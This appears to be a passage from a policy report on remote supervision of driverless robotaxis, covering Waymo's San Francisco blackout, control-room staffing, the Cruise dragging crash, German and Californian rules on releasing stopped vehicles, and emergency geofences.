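The system also worked for the first hours of this outage. Waymo detected some failed signals as early as noon but reports no notable difficulties until late afternoon. At about 5 p.m., vehicles began sending far more requests than usual, and answers took longer. Some vehicles waited at junctions with failed signals until someone replied. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and began parking its vehicles or recalling them to the depot more quickly. It resumed service the next day, except where the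 power was still out.

Over the day, the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the vehicle manually. According to Waymo, the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, puts the manual retrievals at 63 or more. Its summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, which 829 vehicles made at an average of about two each.

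The city's records are less favourable. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the emergency, fire and police departments, identifies 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times between roughly 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo vehicle delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city documented at least four vehicles that first responders had moved, while Waymo knew of two.

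SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the blackout from those of the vehicles, and that its staff had more urgent things to do than keep records. But the delay on the hotline is well documented, and it matters for staffing because the people who could have told Waymo which vehicles to move first were waiting in its queue.

Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service at 5:55. Taking no new passengers does not clear vehicles already stopped at dark junctions, and a vehicle returning to the depot may have to cross more of them. Suspending service at 5 p.m. would have been far more effective. Waymo had begun returning some vehicles at about 3 p.m., but it did so because its own facilities had lost power.

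The reason for the suspension is not entirely clear. In its filing, Waymo cites the slow responses and the congestion. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie recalls phoning the chief executive to ask that the cars leave the road immediately, which the company did. Both accounts may be true, but control room staff should be able to notice that their own queue is growing without a call from the mayor.

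The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a Level 4 vehicle waiting for remote help should either keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition. Because of the stops in junctions and active lanes, he wants SAE International to set a minimum standard for that condition. Under such a standard, a vehicle still waiting for an answer would have to clear the junction by itself, so a slow reply would still cause delay but block fewer streets.

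### What Waymo has changed

Waymo says it now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the vehicles more context and reduces the number of requests. According to SFCTA, Waymo representatives at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 described more training for hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

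Marking a region is the most valuable of these changes because it reduces the work rather than just speeding it up. The alert helps only if someone on duty has the authority to act on it, for instance by holding vehicles back without first calling a manager.

Both are tailored to dark traffic lights. An earthquake could block roads, damage signals and cause network failures at once, and the vehicles would then send many different kinds of requests. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should require a company that has mishandled a blackout to prove it can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rulemaking. San Francisco's agencies asked for mandatory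 emergency plans that scale with the fleet. KQED reported that a city supervisor sent a letter of inquiry after another traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026.

### How many people a fleet needs

The number of people kept busy equals the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each takes, in hours. If each vehicle in a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 sends one request an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the work totals 30,000 seconds an hour, enough to occupy 8.3 people. If each vehicle sends 20 requests an hour, the work occupies about 167.

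Eight people would not be enough even on the normal day, because requests arrive irregularly. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives the average wait if requests arrive at random and vary in length. With nine people on duty, the average wait is about 34 seconds, long enough for a vehicle to hold up the traffic behind it. With ten it is about 9 seconds, and with twelve it is under 2 seconds, so the vehicle only pauses.

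Now suppose a blackout begins while twelve people are on duty, and each vehicle needs an answer after every three minutes of driving. The twelve can answer 1,440 requests an hour, enough to keep 72 vehicles moving. The others join the queue as they reach their next difficult junction. After a quarter of an hour, about 900 of the 1,000 vehicles are standing still, and they wait an average of 38 minutes for an answer. The queue stops growing only because waiting vehicles send no new requests.

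Calling in reserve staff would hardly help, because the queue forms before they can reach their desks. The fleet manager has to reduce the number of requests, either by sending the vehicles information that makes a request unnecessary or by parking most of the fleet before it reaches the dark junctions. Halving the requests has the same effect as doubling the staff, and software can do it within minutes.

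Staffing depends just as much on the time each request takes. If a supervisor needs 162 seconds per request, the longest time in the studies cited by Dix and colleagues, requests occupy 45 people on the normal day and 900 during the blackout.

### What a fixed ratio can do

On the same invented assumptions of 1,000 vehicles and 30 seconds per request, fixed ratios would have the following effects.

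| People to vehicles | People on duty | Share of time busy on a normal day | Requests per vehicle per hour they can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 333 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 1 to 5 | 200 | 4% | 24 |
| 1 to 43 | 23 | 36% | 2.8 |

The last row corresponds to Waymo's actual ratio. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the company has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 robotaxis. That can be enough on ordinary days and still fail in a blackout, when every vehicle in a city needs help for the same reason. Regulators who check only the average workload would miss this problem.

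A ratio of one to five would just cover the hypothetical blackout, but the staff would have nothing to do for 96 per cent of a normal day. This is expensive and produces the underload that Dix and colleagues warn about. But a fixed ratio is easy for inspectors to check, and a company cannot quietly reduce it when money is short. It makes most sense as a minimum, combined with a limit on how long a vehicle may wait.

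California considered a fixed staffing ratio and then moved away from it. A legislative analysis lists amendments that changed the proposed minimum from one remote assistant or driver per three passenger vehicles to one per five. The official digest of the signed act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), contains no ratio, although GovBuddy's own summary still gives one to three. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028.

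Under the act, manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own hazard analysis and planning, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. Peak demand is the right basis for these requirements, but a manufacturer that plans only for a small outage can produce a low estimate of it. The authority should therefore ask which events the manufacturer assumed.

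The staffing duty also has an exception for vehicles whose mobile connection is affected by wider network failures outside the manufacturer's control. This is reasonable because extra staff cannot help a vehicle they cannot reach. But a large power failure can also disable mobile masts, so the exception may apply during the events that cause the most requests, leaving the vehicles to clear the road on their own.

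The emergency line needs its own staff. California law requires manufacturers to answer it within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the situation of all the company's vehicles on public roads. If the same people also answer the vehicles' requests, both queues will grow at the same time, as they did in San Francisco.

### Where the staff sit and what companies disclose

Public information about control rooms comes largely from political inquiries. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to his office, none of the seven disclosed how often its remote staff help the vehicles. Without this figure, outsiders cannot work out how many remote staff a company needs. At the March hearing, Waymo also declined to give the San Francisco supervisors its ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

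Waymo was the only one of the seven companies to use overseas remote assistants, who make up half of its total. They must hold a local driving licence rather than an American one. Waymo had told a Senate committee that it has staff in the Philippines. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour.

The senator's report treats the distance between remote staff and vehicles as a safety risk, partly because it adds delay. Waymo reported one-way delays of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its overseas staff. As with stopping distances, the extra tenth of a second matters little compared with the time someone needs to understand the scene. The report cites research finding that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no such threshold exists for remote assistance.

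Local knowledge is the stronger argument for requiring a licence. Someone who has never driven in the United States may not know the rule about stopped school buses. Requiring an American licence is one way to ensure that remote drivers know such rules, and specific training with a test is another. The new Californian act requires remote drivers to work in the United States and hold a licence valid for California.

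Overseas staff can also reduce night work if a company has teams in several time zones. In a blackout, it matters more whether a second team can take over the first team's requests within minutes, and whether it has ever practised doing so.

### Practising the rare event

Section 14(2) of the AFGBV requires annual training for the supervisor's helpers, including a practical test on simulated malfunctions. The test assesses people individually, so it does not show whether a control room has enough staff to cope with the overload a blackout causes. A supervisor who answers every simulated request correctly in 30 seconds would pass, but the fleet could still come to a standstill because too few people were on duty.

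Operators should therefore add a group exercise with the normal roster on an ordinary evening. Software can generate several hundred requests within ten minutes while someone rings the emergency line. The company can record how long the team takes to notice the pattern, how long callers wait and when someone decides to hold the fleet back.

The exercise should not be announced in detail, or the company will add staff for the day. At least one run should also include a dangerous vehicle that sends no request and is reported only by a passenger or a police officer. That report should arrive when the queue is longest, because a supervisor is most likely to overlook it then.

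## After the vehicle has stopped: checking, moving and restarting it

A stopped vehicle can still cause harm if its driving system moves it again with someone underneath, or if it is standing where another vehicle could hit it. Supervisors therefore need to work in a fixed order, first securing the scene, then speaking to the passengers, finding the cause, deciding how the vehicle will leave, and only then releasing it. The order changes if the vehicle is standing in a dangerous place.

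### From standstill to release

To secure the scene, the supervisor makes sure the vehicle cannot set off by itself. If it may have touched a person or an object that nobody can identify, the supervisor should switch off the driving function and check every camera, including those that show the ground beside the wheels. If the recording shows someone in front of the vehicle before the impact and nobody afterwards, that person may be underneath, and only someone at the scene can rule this out. The German ordinance's list of possible safety measures for manufacturers includes a way for emergency crews to shut down the automated functions after an accident, so that the vehicle responds only to manual operation.

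Section 1f(2) of the German Road Traffic Act requires the technical supervisor to contact the occupants without delay when the vehicle enters the minimal risk state. Occupants may have felt a bump or smelled smoke that no sensor registered, so the supervisor should ask what they noticed. Whether they should stay inside depends on where the vehicle has stopped. On a motorway, the usual breakdown advice is to get out on the side away from the traffic and wait behind the crash barrier. On a city street with cars and bicycles passing on both sides, it may be safer to wait inside for a field worker.

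Section 14(3) of the ordinance from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires the technical supervisor to investigate what triggered the minimal risk state and whether it was necessary, and to document the result, before ending that state. For a taxi halted by a fire hose, the supervisor can briefly record that the system detected an object it could not classify, that the object was a hose in use, that the stop was necessary, and that firefighters have since removed the hose.

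The ordinance sets no minimum depth for this investigation and makes no allowance for many vehicles stopping for the same reason. If the 1,593 long stops in the San Francisco blackout had happened in Germany and counted as minimal risk states, investigating each for five minutes would have taken 133 hours. An operator could prepare one finding for the whole event, have helpers confirm that it applies to each vehicle, and leave the approval to the appointed supervisor. Someone still has to check each vehicle's surroundings, because a person may have walked in front of it since it stopped.

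The report on the investigation after a stop may also be deleted before an injured person sues. Section 13(4) requires the keeper or the supervisor to keep signed reports on maintenance and "further investigations" for six months and then delete them. It is unclear whether this covers that report, so an operator should settle the question with the authority in advance.

The supervisor then chooses one of four outcomes.

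| Outcome | When it fits | Who acts | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stays | Someone may be under or against it, police need the scene, or the cause is unknown and the place is safe | Supervisor keeps the driving function off | It may block the road |
| It drives itself | The cause lay outside the vehicle and has gone, or the supervisor has approved a way round it | Supervisor releases it | Not permitted while the defect that caused the stop remains |
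| Someone drives it by hand | It has a defect, but steering and brakes work | Licensed person in or beside it | Someone has to get there first |
| A recovery service tows it | Steering, brakes or wheels are damaged, or nobody can drive it | Recovery service | Often the slowest option |

If a defect triggered the stop, section 14(3) requires the technical supervisor to drive the vehicle manually until the defect is durably repaired. A restart that only clears the fault message would hardly count as a durable repair. Under Annex 1, the person driving must be on board or within six metres of the vehicle with a remote control, in which case it may move no faster than walking pace. A supervisor in a distant control room can do neither, so in practice a licensed field worker has to drive as the supervisor's helper. A shuttle without a driver's seat may move only at walking pace. At 5 km/h, two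 kilometres to the depot would take 24 minutes, so a tow truck may be quicker.

If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, section 14(3) requires its removal from the road without delay, regardless of the rules on prior investigation and manual driving. The supervisor investigates afterwards, using the stored driving data. A defective vehicle with conventional controls may not drive itself away in this situation, because Annex 1 bars anyone from reactivating the automated function while the technical equipment is impaired. The ordinance is unclear about shuttles without such controls. A shuttle could perhaps use its emergency driving function, but the ordinance's word for the removal, *Abtransport*, suggests that someone else takes the vehicle away.

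The exception applies when the stop endangers the safety and ease ("Sicherheit und Leichtigkeit") of traffic. If delay alone were enough, nearly every stop in a city lane would qualify, and supervisors would routinely investigate afterwards. It is more sensible to limit the exception to cases where somebody could get hurt.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Section 14(3) does not mention people trapped under the vehicle, but a crash in San Francisco shows why an operator's own instructions must mention them. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, published an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024).

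At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle in the next lane. The Cruise vehicle started braking a quarter of a second before it hit her. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting her, although its calculation shows that the vehicle would just have avoided her if it had braked half a second earlier, as she landed. After the contact, the vehicle moved as follows.

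| Time after contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The vehicle hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel has run over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a first stop, which lasts less than 0.1 seconds |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 5.8 s | Differences between the wheel speeds put the system into a fault state, which triggers an immediate stop |
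| 8.8 s | It comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put based on what the vehicle had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the impact, the laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the adjacent lane, so the software registered a side collision and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The vehicle was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop.

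Exponent reviewed 19 work orders and found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash, but Cruise described the vehicle's behaviour as a defect in its recall filing. The classification matters because section 14(3) requires manual driving only after a defect. If a misjudgement by software running as designed is not a defect, the supervisor may release the vehicle once the investigation is complete. Operators should still treat such a misjudgement as a defect, because the same software would probably repeat it.

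### What the remote staff knew

Nobody in the control room could realistically have prevented the second movement, because it began 1.83 seconds after the contact, which is less time than a person needs just to perceive an unfamiliar scene.

It is still uncertain what the remote staff in Arizona saw, and Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish it exactly. According to a Cruise employee's notes of interviews on 10 and 12 October, one operator saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet and could "see and hear the bumps". Another saw that the vehicle "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not check either account, because one operator declined an interview and the other did not reply. The notes do not give times, but the second account is consistent with an operator who began watching after the vehicle had moved off.

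The documents Cruise published also conflict on who classified the crash. According to notes from a meeting the next morning, the remote staff labelled it a "minor collision", while Exponent attributes the choice of manoeuvre to the vehicle's collision detection. Exponent's account is more plausible, since it rests on the vehicle's data and a person could hardly have classified the crash in under two seconds.

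Evidence of the dragging was available almost immediately but took hours to reach the people who needed it. The remote centre received data on the vehicle's movement within seconds. Field workers arrived within 10 to 15 minutes, and one of them photographed a trail of blood on the road. He had been told to bring his phone to the company instead of uploading the pictures to the usual channel, and they took until as late as 2:23 a.m. to enter the database. Meanwhile, police had let Cruise take the vehicle away in exchange for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, a director used the remote centre's data to work out that the vehicle had moved with the pedestrian underneath, and told colleagues.

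Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Cruise had spoken to the remote operators before the October interviews. It recommended questioning the operators soon after a crash and adding trained investigators to the response team. An investigation of the kind section 14(3) requires would have begun with the same questions, but it might still have gone wrong if the supervisor had relied on the short video.

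### What Cruise changed, and who should release a vehicle

Cruise changed the collision detection software. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), dated 7 November, covers 950 driverless systems and states that the vehicle would have remained stationary with the update. The company had installed the update on its supervised test fleet and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before resuming driverless service, which it had paused after California suspended its permits. The remedy still left the software to decide whether to move after a collision, and neither recall filing mentions a correction to the map or a requirement for a person to approve such movement.

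Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. Its vehicles had driven just over five million miles by the time of the crash. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is 39 per cent if they happen once per 10 million miles on average, and about 5 per cent if they happen once per 100 million. A single crash proves little, but it makes the 100-million-mile figure look doubtful.

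There are good reasons to let the software move a vehicle after a collision. Many collisions are minor, clearing the lane avoids a second impact, and a person may take a while to connect remotely. But the software's information is least reliable just after an impact, when the object it was tracking may be too close for its sensors to detect. As with the decision to stop, the two possible errors can be compared. If moving over a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a quarter of an hour, the vehicle should stay put whenever the probability that someone is trapped exceeds about 0.1 per cent.

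A remote supervisor can release a vehicle that has touched nothing, once the cause of the stop is clear. After contact with another vehicle, the supervisor should first check the cameras and speak to the passengers. After possible contact with a person or an unidentified object, the vehicle should not move at all until someone on the scene has looked underneath and confirmed to the supervisor that it can be released. The rule should not depend on where the vehicle was hit, because the Cruise software got that wrong. A remote supervisor might also have missed the pedestrian, whose legs were visible in the wide-angle view from the left side but easy to overlook among nine pictures.

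### When standing still is the greater danger

Other drivers have to notice a vehicle stopped in a fast lane in time to avoid it. Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. If they then brake at 6 m/s², they need 44 to 58 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 120 to 148 metres from 100 km/h. A vehicle just beyond a bend on a rural road may therefore be impossible to avoid, even with its hazard lights on, because drivers may not see it soon enough. The supervisor should have the vehicle moved as soon as someone has confirmed that nobody is trapped. If nobody can move it quickly, the supervisor should ask the police to warn or stop traffic.

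If the vehicle has stopped on a rail crossing, the passengers have to get out and away from the track before anyone investigates. The supervisor should alert the railway at the same time, because trains need a long distance to stop. If the vehicle can move and nobody is underneath, it should leave the crossing even if the cause of the stop is unknown. If someone is trapped, the only safe course is to stop the trains, so the supervisor's screen should show the railway's emergency number.

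The danger of stopping on an ambulance route is harder to recognise, because the person at risk may be streets away and the vehicle's cameras show an ordinary lane. The supervisor usually learns of a blocked ambulance through a call from its crew or dispatcher. While the investigation continues, the supervisor can plan how the vehicle would clear the lane, so that it can move at once if the call comes.

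### Does a stationary vehicle count as being in a minimal risk condition?

On one view, any stable standstill counts as a minimal risk condition. J3016 supports this where it treats the condition as the best state the vehicle can reach. An inspector can easily check whether a vehicle is standing still, and a manufacturer is not blamed when a street has no free kerb space. The broad definition also protects people around the vehicle if the law requires a person to release the vehicle before the condition ends.

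The opposing view is that a vehicle blocking a junction has not reached a low-risk state. Bryant Walker Smith called for a minimum standard for this reason after the San Francisco blackout. If any stop counts as low-risk, a company can report a blocked junction as a success and has less incentive to build vehicles that find better places to stop.

Both meanings appear in Cruise's documents. The company designed its pull-over manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition away from active traffic if possible. However, its scale of fault levels ranked vehicles by how much driving ability they had left to reach such a condition, and at the most severe level a vehicle could only stop quickly in its lane with its hazard lights on.

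The crash shows a problem with the stricter meaning. The vehicle had stopped, but the software moved it again, partly because it did not classify the place as acceptable. A requirement to reach a good place therefore needs an exception for collisions, or it could lead the software to drive on with someone underneath the vehicle.

German law handles this better by separating the vehicle's state from the danger it poses. Section 14(3) expressly provides for a minimal risk state that endangers traffic, so a vehicle can be in that state and still be in the wrong place. The supervisor's duties before release depend on the state, and the urgency of removal depends on the danger. It is unclear whether a vehicle that merely pauses at a dark traffic light and waits for an answer is in the minimal risk state. If it is, the supervisor must investigate the pause before the vehicle continues. A time threshold,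 such as the two minutes in Waymo's blackout figures, would settle this, although any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

### A release checklist

Before releasing a vehicle, the supervisor should be able to answer yes to every question below. If the vehicle endangers traffic where it stands, questions 4 to 7 can wait until it has been moved, but question 1 cannot.

| | Question | Basis | If the answer is no or unclear |
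|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has someone accounted for every person or object the vehicle may have touched, by looking underneath if necessary? | Cruise crash | Keep the driving function off and send someone |
| 2 | Have police and rescue crews finished with the vehicle and the scene? | Cruise crash | Leave it in place and preserve the data |
| 3 | Do the passengers know what will happen next? | Road Traffic Act, section 1f(2) | Speak to them first |
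| 4 | Does the record state what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary? | Ordinance, section 14(3) | Investigate |
| 5 | Is the vehicle free of defects, including unexplained software behaviour? | Section 14(3); Annex 1 | Drive it by hand or tow it until someone has repaired it |
| 6 | After a collision or repair, has it passed the usual daily check of brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis and sensors? | Section 13(7), extended to this case | Take it to the depot |
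| 7 | Has the cause gone, or has the supervisor approved a way round it? | Section 14(3), by extension | Hold the vehicle |
| 8 | Do current images from all sides show a clear path? | Cruise crash | Wait or send a field worker |
| 9 | Can the control room stop the vehicle again at once? | Section 8(1) no. 2 | Do not release it remotely |
| 10 | Has an authorised person given and logged the release? | Annex 1 no. 2, for vehicles without conventional controls | The vehicle stays |

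## Stops ordered by police, fire services and passengers

Police officers, firefighters and passengers often see the need to stop a vehicle before the control room does, but they cannot press the supervisor's stop button. They can signal to the vehicle, contact the company, take manual control of the vehicle or, in California, make the company clear an area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles regulates these options in rules that became final on 28 April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

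### What people at the scene can do

A police officer can order a stop most quickly by raising a hand, which needs no phone or radio, but this works only if the driving system recognises the officer and interprets the gesture correctly. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that they designed the system to detect and respond to first responders and active emergency vehicles.

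Such a certificate is weak evidence of how a vehicle behaves on the street. The extended stop sign on a school bus is a much simpler signal than a gesture, yet Waymo vehicles had passed stopped buses 19 times that school year by November 2025, according to a letter from Austin's school district cited by the Austin Chronicle. Officers should therefore stay out of a vehicle's path until it has stopped.

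| Means | Who can use it | Time limit in California | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signal | Police and others directing traffic | None | The vehicle may misread it |
| Emergency line, or voice device on the vehicle | Emergency officials | Answer within 30 seconds | The caller may still wait for action |
| Manual override | Police and firefighters | None | Some vehicles may not have one |
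| Emergency geofence | Emergency officials | Company must direct its fleet within two minutes | Vehicles may be unable to leave |
| Passenger's request | Passengers | None | The company decides how the vehicle responds |

### Thirty seconds to answer

The main duties come from section 38751 of the California Vehicle Code, added by Assembly Bill 1777 of 2024. The section, reproduced by FindLaw, took effect on 1 July 2026 and applies to companies whose vehicles run without a human operator on board. It requires a staffed emergency line and a two-way voice device on every vehicle, which lets a firefighter standing next to a taxi reach the control room without knowing a telephone number. On either channel, a remote operator must respond within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

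California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, its rules for commercial service, repeats these duties in looser terms. The statute requires the person who answers the phone to have the power to immobilise the vehicle, but the DMV's rules require only that the company have remote staff with that power. A company that followed only the DMV's rules could have calls answered by someone who must then find a colleague with that power, and the 30 seconds would not cover that search.

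The time limit also does not cover anything after the call is answered. A company could pick up after 20 seconds, note the address and still leave the caller on hold, as happened to a San Francisco dispatcher in the December 2025 blackout. Cities should agree with each company on a second time limit, from the request to the confirmed stop, and test it in drills.

The DMV enforces the law partly through permits. It may not renew, reinstate or expand a permit unless the company certifies that it meets the requirements for the line, the voice device and the override. A deployment permit has no expiry date, so for commercial services this check matters mainly when a company wants to expand. The statutory duties still apply between these checks.

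Trucks and other commercial vehicles of at least 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) are exempt from the voice device and override requirements. They still need the emergency line and must follow geofences.

### Taking over the vehicle by hand

If a vehicle has an override system that lets someone at the vehicle move it, the company must train police and firefighters to use the system and give them access to it in an emergency. They may then immobilise the vehicle or move it as far as the emergency requires. A vehicle without such a system, for example one built without a steering wheel, can move only with remote help or a tow truck.

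The statute gives this access to "law enforcement and firefighters", which leaves out ambulance crews, although the DMV counts emergency medical personnel as first responders. A paramedic blocked by a taxi therefore has no express right to use the override and has to call the company or find a police officer. Yet one of the worst documented delays during the blackout was to an ambulance. According to SFCTA, Waymo vehicles also blocked firefighters on their way to two fires that day, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

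Each manufacturer must also publish a plan for first responders and review it at least once a year. The plan must explain how to approach the vehicle, disconnect its power, find out whether anyone is inside and help them out. It must also explain how to switch off the automated mode and check that it is off. In light of the Cruise crash, this last check is the most important, because a firefighter may be reaching under a vehicle that could otherwise start moving again.

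### The emergency geofence

An emergency geofencing message is an order to a company to have its vehicles leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. The statute defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence" that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. Peace officers, first responders and emergency dispatchers may issue the message, and the list is not exhaustive. The statute does not require the sender to hold a particular rank or have a supervisor's approval.

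The official may describe the place by address, junction or coordinates and must give an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The official can extend this period, and the statute sets no maximum. The statute also does not specify how the company should check that the message is genuine. The company and the agency can agree on a method when they set up the connection, which the company must do within 30 business days of the agency's request.

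The two-minute rule gives a company two minutes to send instructions to its fleet, but sets no deadline for the last vehicle to leave the emergency zone. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* misdescribes it as a power to clear vehicles from emergency zones within two minutes. The DMV's announcement adds to the confusion by stating both that companies must direct their fleets within two minutes and that vehicles already inside "must exit".

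The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose vehicles violate a geofence, depending on the circumstances, but the provisions on restriction and suspension don't include a fine. Since 1 July, police have also been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when one of its vehicles breaks traffic law. It is unclear whether police could send a notice when a vehicle enters a geofenced area after the company has issued its direction on time, because the company's statutory duty is to issue the direction.

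The DMV's draft of April 2025 proposed a stricter geofence, under which vehicles could not operate in the area until the agency that had issued the message allowed them to return (California DMV, 2025). Stakeholders objected that this went beyond the statute, and the DMV agreed (California DMV, *Final Statement of Reasons*). An early version of the bill, summarised by the California Assembly, would have required officials to tell the company when the emergency was over. The enacted text omits that duty, so a geofence now expires unless someone extends it.

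Automatic expiry prevents a forgotten geofence from closing a street for days. But a fire may last longer than expected, and the person who set the duration may be too busy to extend it. Companies could reduce this risk by asking the agency, ten minutes before expiry, whether the emergency is over.

A geofence differs from other orders to stop in that it requires vehicles to move, which can be dangerous.

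### One order, minute by minute

Suppose a warehouse catches fire at 6 p.m. and the incident commander wants every automated vehicle out of a circle with a radius of 300 metres. Vehicles travel at 30 km/h when traffic flows freely. The times below are illustrative, except for the two-minute limit.

| Time | Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | The commander asks the dispatcher for a geofence | Nobody thinks of it while the crews are arriving |
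| 6:01 | The dispatcher sends the location, radius and a duration of two hours to each company | The message gives an address but no radius, or one company has no working connection |
| 6:01 to 6:03 | Each company checks the sender, draws the area and directs its fleet | Vehicles keep driving towards the fire |
| 6:03 | Vehicles outside change their routes, and those inside start to leave | A vehicle without a connection does not receive the direction |
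| 6:04 | Vehicles with a clear road are out | Diverted vehicles crowd into the same parallel street |
| 6:09 | Vehicles in a queue moving at 3 km/h are out | Fire engines or a hose block the exit |
| 8:01 | The geofence expires unless an official extends it | The fire is still burning |

A taxi at 30 km/h travels one kilometre in two minutes, so one that was 700 metres outside the circle at 6:01 could be beside the warehouse at 6:03 even if the company met its deadline. A geofence protects the scene against vehicles that would arrive later. For those already close, the dispatcher should also call the emergency line and ask for an immediate stop, or the crew should use the voice device on the vehicle.

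Vehicles trapped in traffic cannot obey an order to leave, and forcing a way out can do more damage than staying. In October 2025 a Waymo vehicle entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose line and remained stuck once the line filled with pressurised water, according to a fire official quoted by the Austin Chronicle. The Californian rules also make no express exception for vehicles that may have someone underneath, so the company should keep these where they are and tell the commander why.

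The commander may not know which vehicles are still inside the area, because the statute does not require the company to report them. A short reply from the company would be enough, such as "eleven vehicles were inside, nine have left, two are standing on the east side". The fire service could then send someone to move those two or work around them.

Passengers may be travelling to an address inside the geofence. The taxi has to set them down at the edge or take them elsewhere, and a wheelchair user may need a different place from the nearest kerb. A passenger dropped at the edge may walk towards the fire, so the supervisor has to speak to passengers before they get out. In an evacuation, a geofence could keep out empty taxis that people inside could use to escape. An official who wants those taxis available would have to draw the geofence so that they can still enter.

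Orders are likely to overlap in a large emergency. The police might close the streets north of a fire while the fire service closes those to the south, leaving a vehicle between them with no permitted way out. An officer may also wave a taxi into an area that a dispatcher has closed. The statute does not rank these orders. Having one dispatch centre send all geofences for a city would help. Where orders still conflict, the vehicle should stop where it causes the least obstruction and a supervisor should call the dispatcher, because the driving system cannot tell which official has better information.

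### When a passenger asks the vehicle to stop

Passengers usually ask for a stop through a button on the vehicle's screen or in the app, or by speaking to remote staff. In California, the companies largely decide how to respond. The DMV's rules define a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle, who may summon it or enter a destination, so a request to stop amounts to a change of destination. Section 228.08(b) of the deployment rules requires driverless vehicles to have a way for passengers to talk to remote staff if a failure or another condition endangers them, but it does not require a stop control.

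German law goes further by requiring that the technical supervisor or the occupants be able to deactivate the vehicle at any time. The word "or" leaves it unclear whether every vehicle needs a control for passengers.

A passenger may be the only person who smells smoke or sees that a friend has stopped breathing, which is a good reason to let passengers stop the vehicle. However, passengers may be drunk, panicked or very young, and someone who wants to get out at once may not notice that the vehicle is in a tunnel. An operator can therefore provide two controls. An ordinary request would take the vehicle to the next suitable kerb. An emergency control would trigger the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately and open a voice connection, so the supervisor could ask what was wrong and, if necessary, change the stopping place.

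Passengers can also be the target of a stop. The Next Web (2026) describes a case in which Waymo's remote staff kept a car in place with teenagers on board until police arrived. According to an NBC Bay Area report it cites, the staff told the teenagers that the car had mechanical trouble, apparently as a ploy. A police spokesperson said the teenagers were not locked in and could have left at any time.

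Holding the car was defensible, but the false explanation was a mistake. A passenger who learns that remote staff invent faults has less reason to believe them when they say the battery is on fire and everyone must get out. Supervisors can say that the police have asked them to hold the car, or that they cannot give a reason. Doors should remain usable unless opening them would be dangerous.

### The evidence that officials need these powers

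The US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless systems on 8 July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, listed vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. He called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not edge cases.

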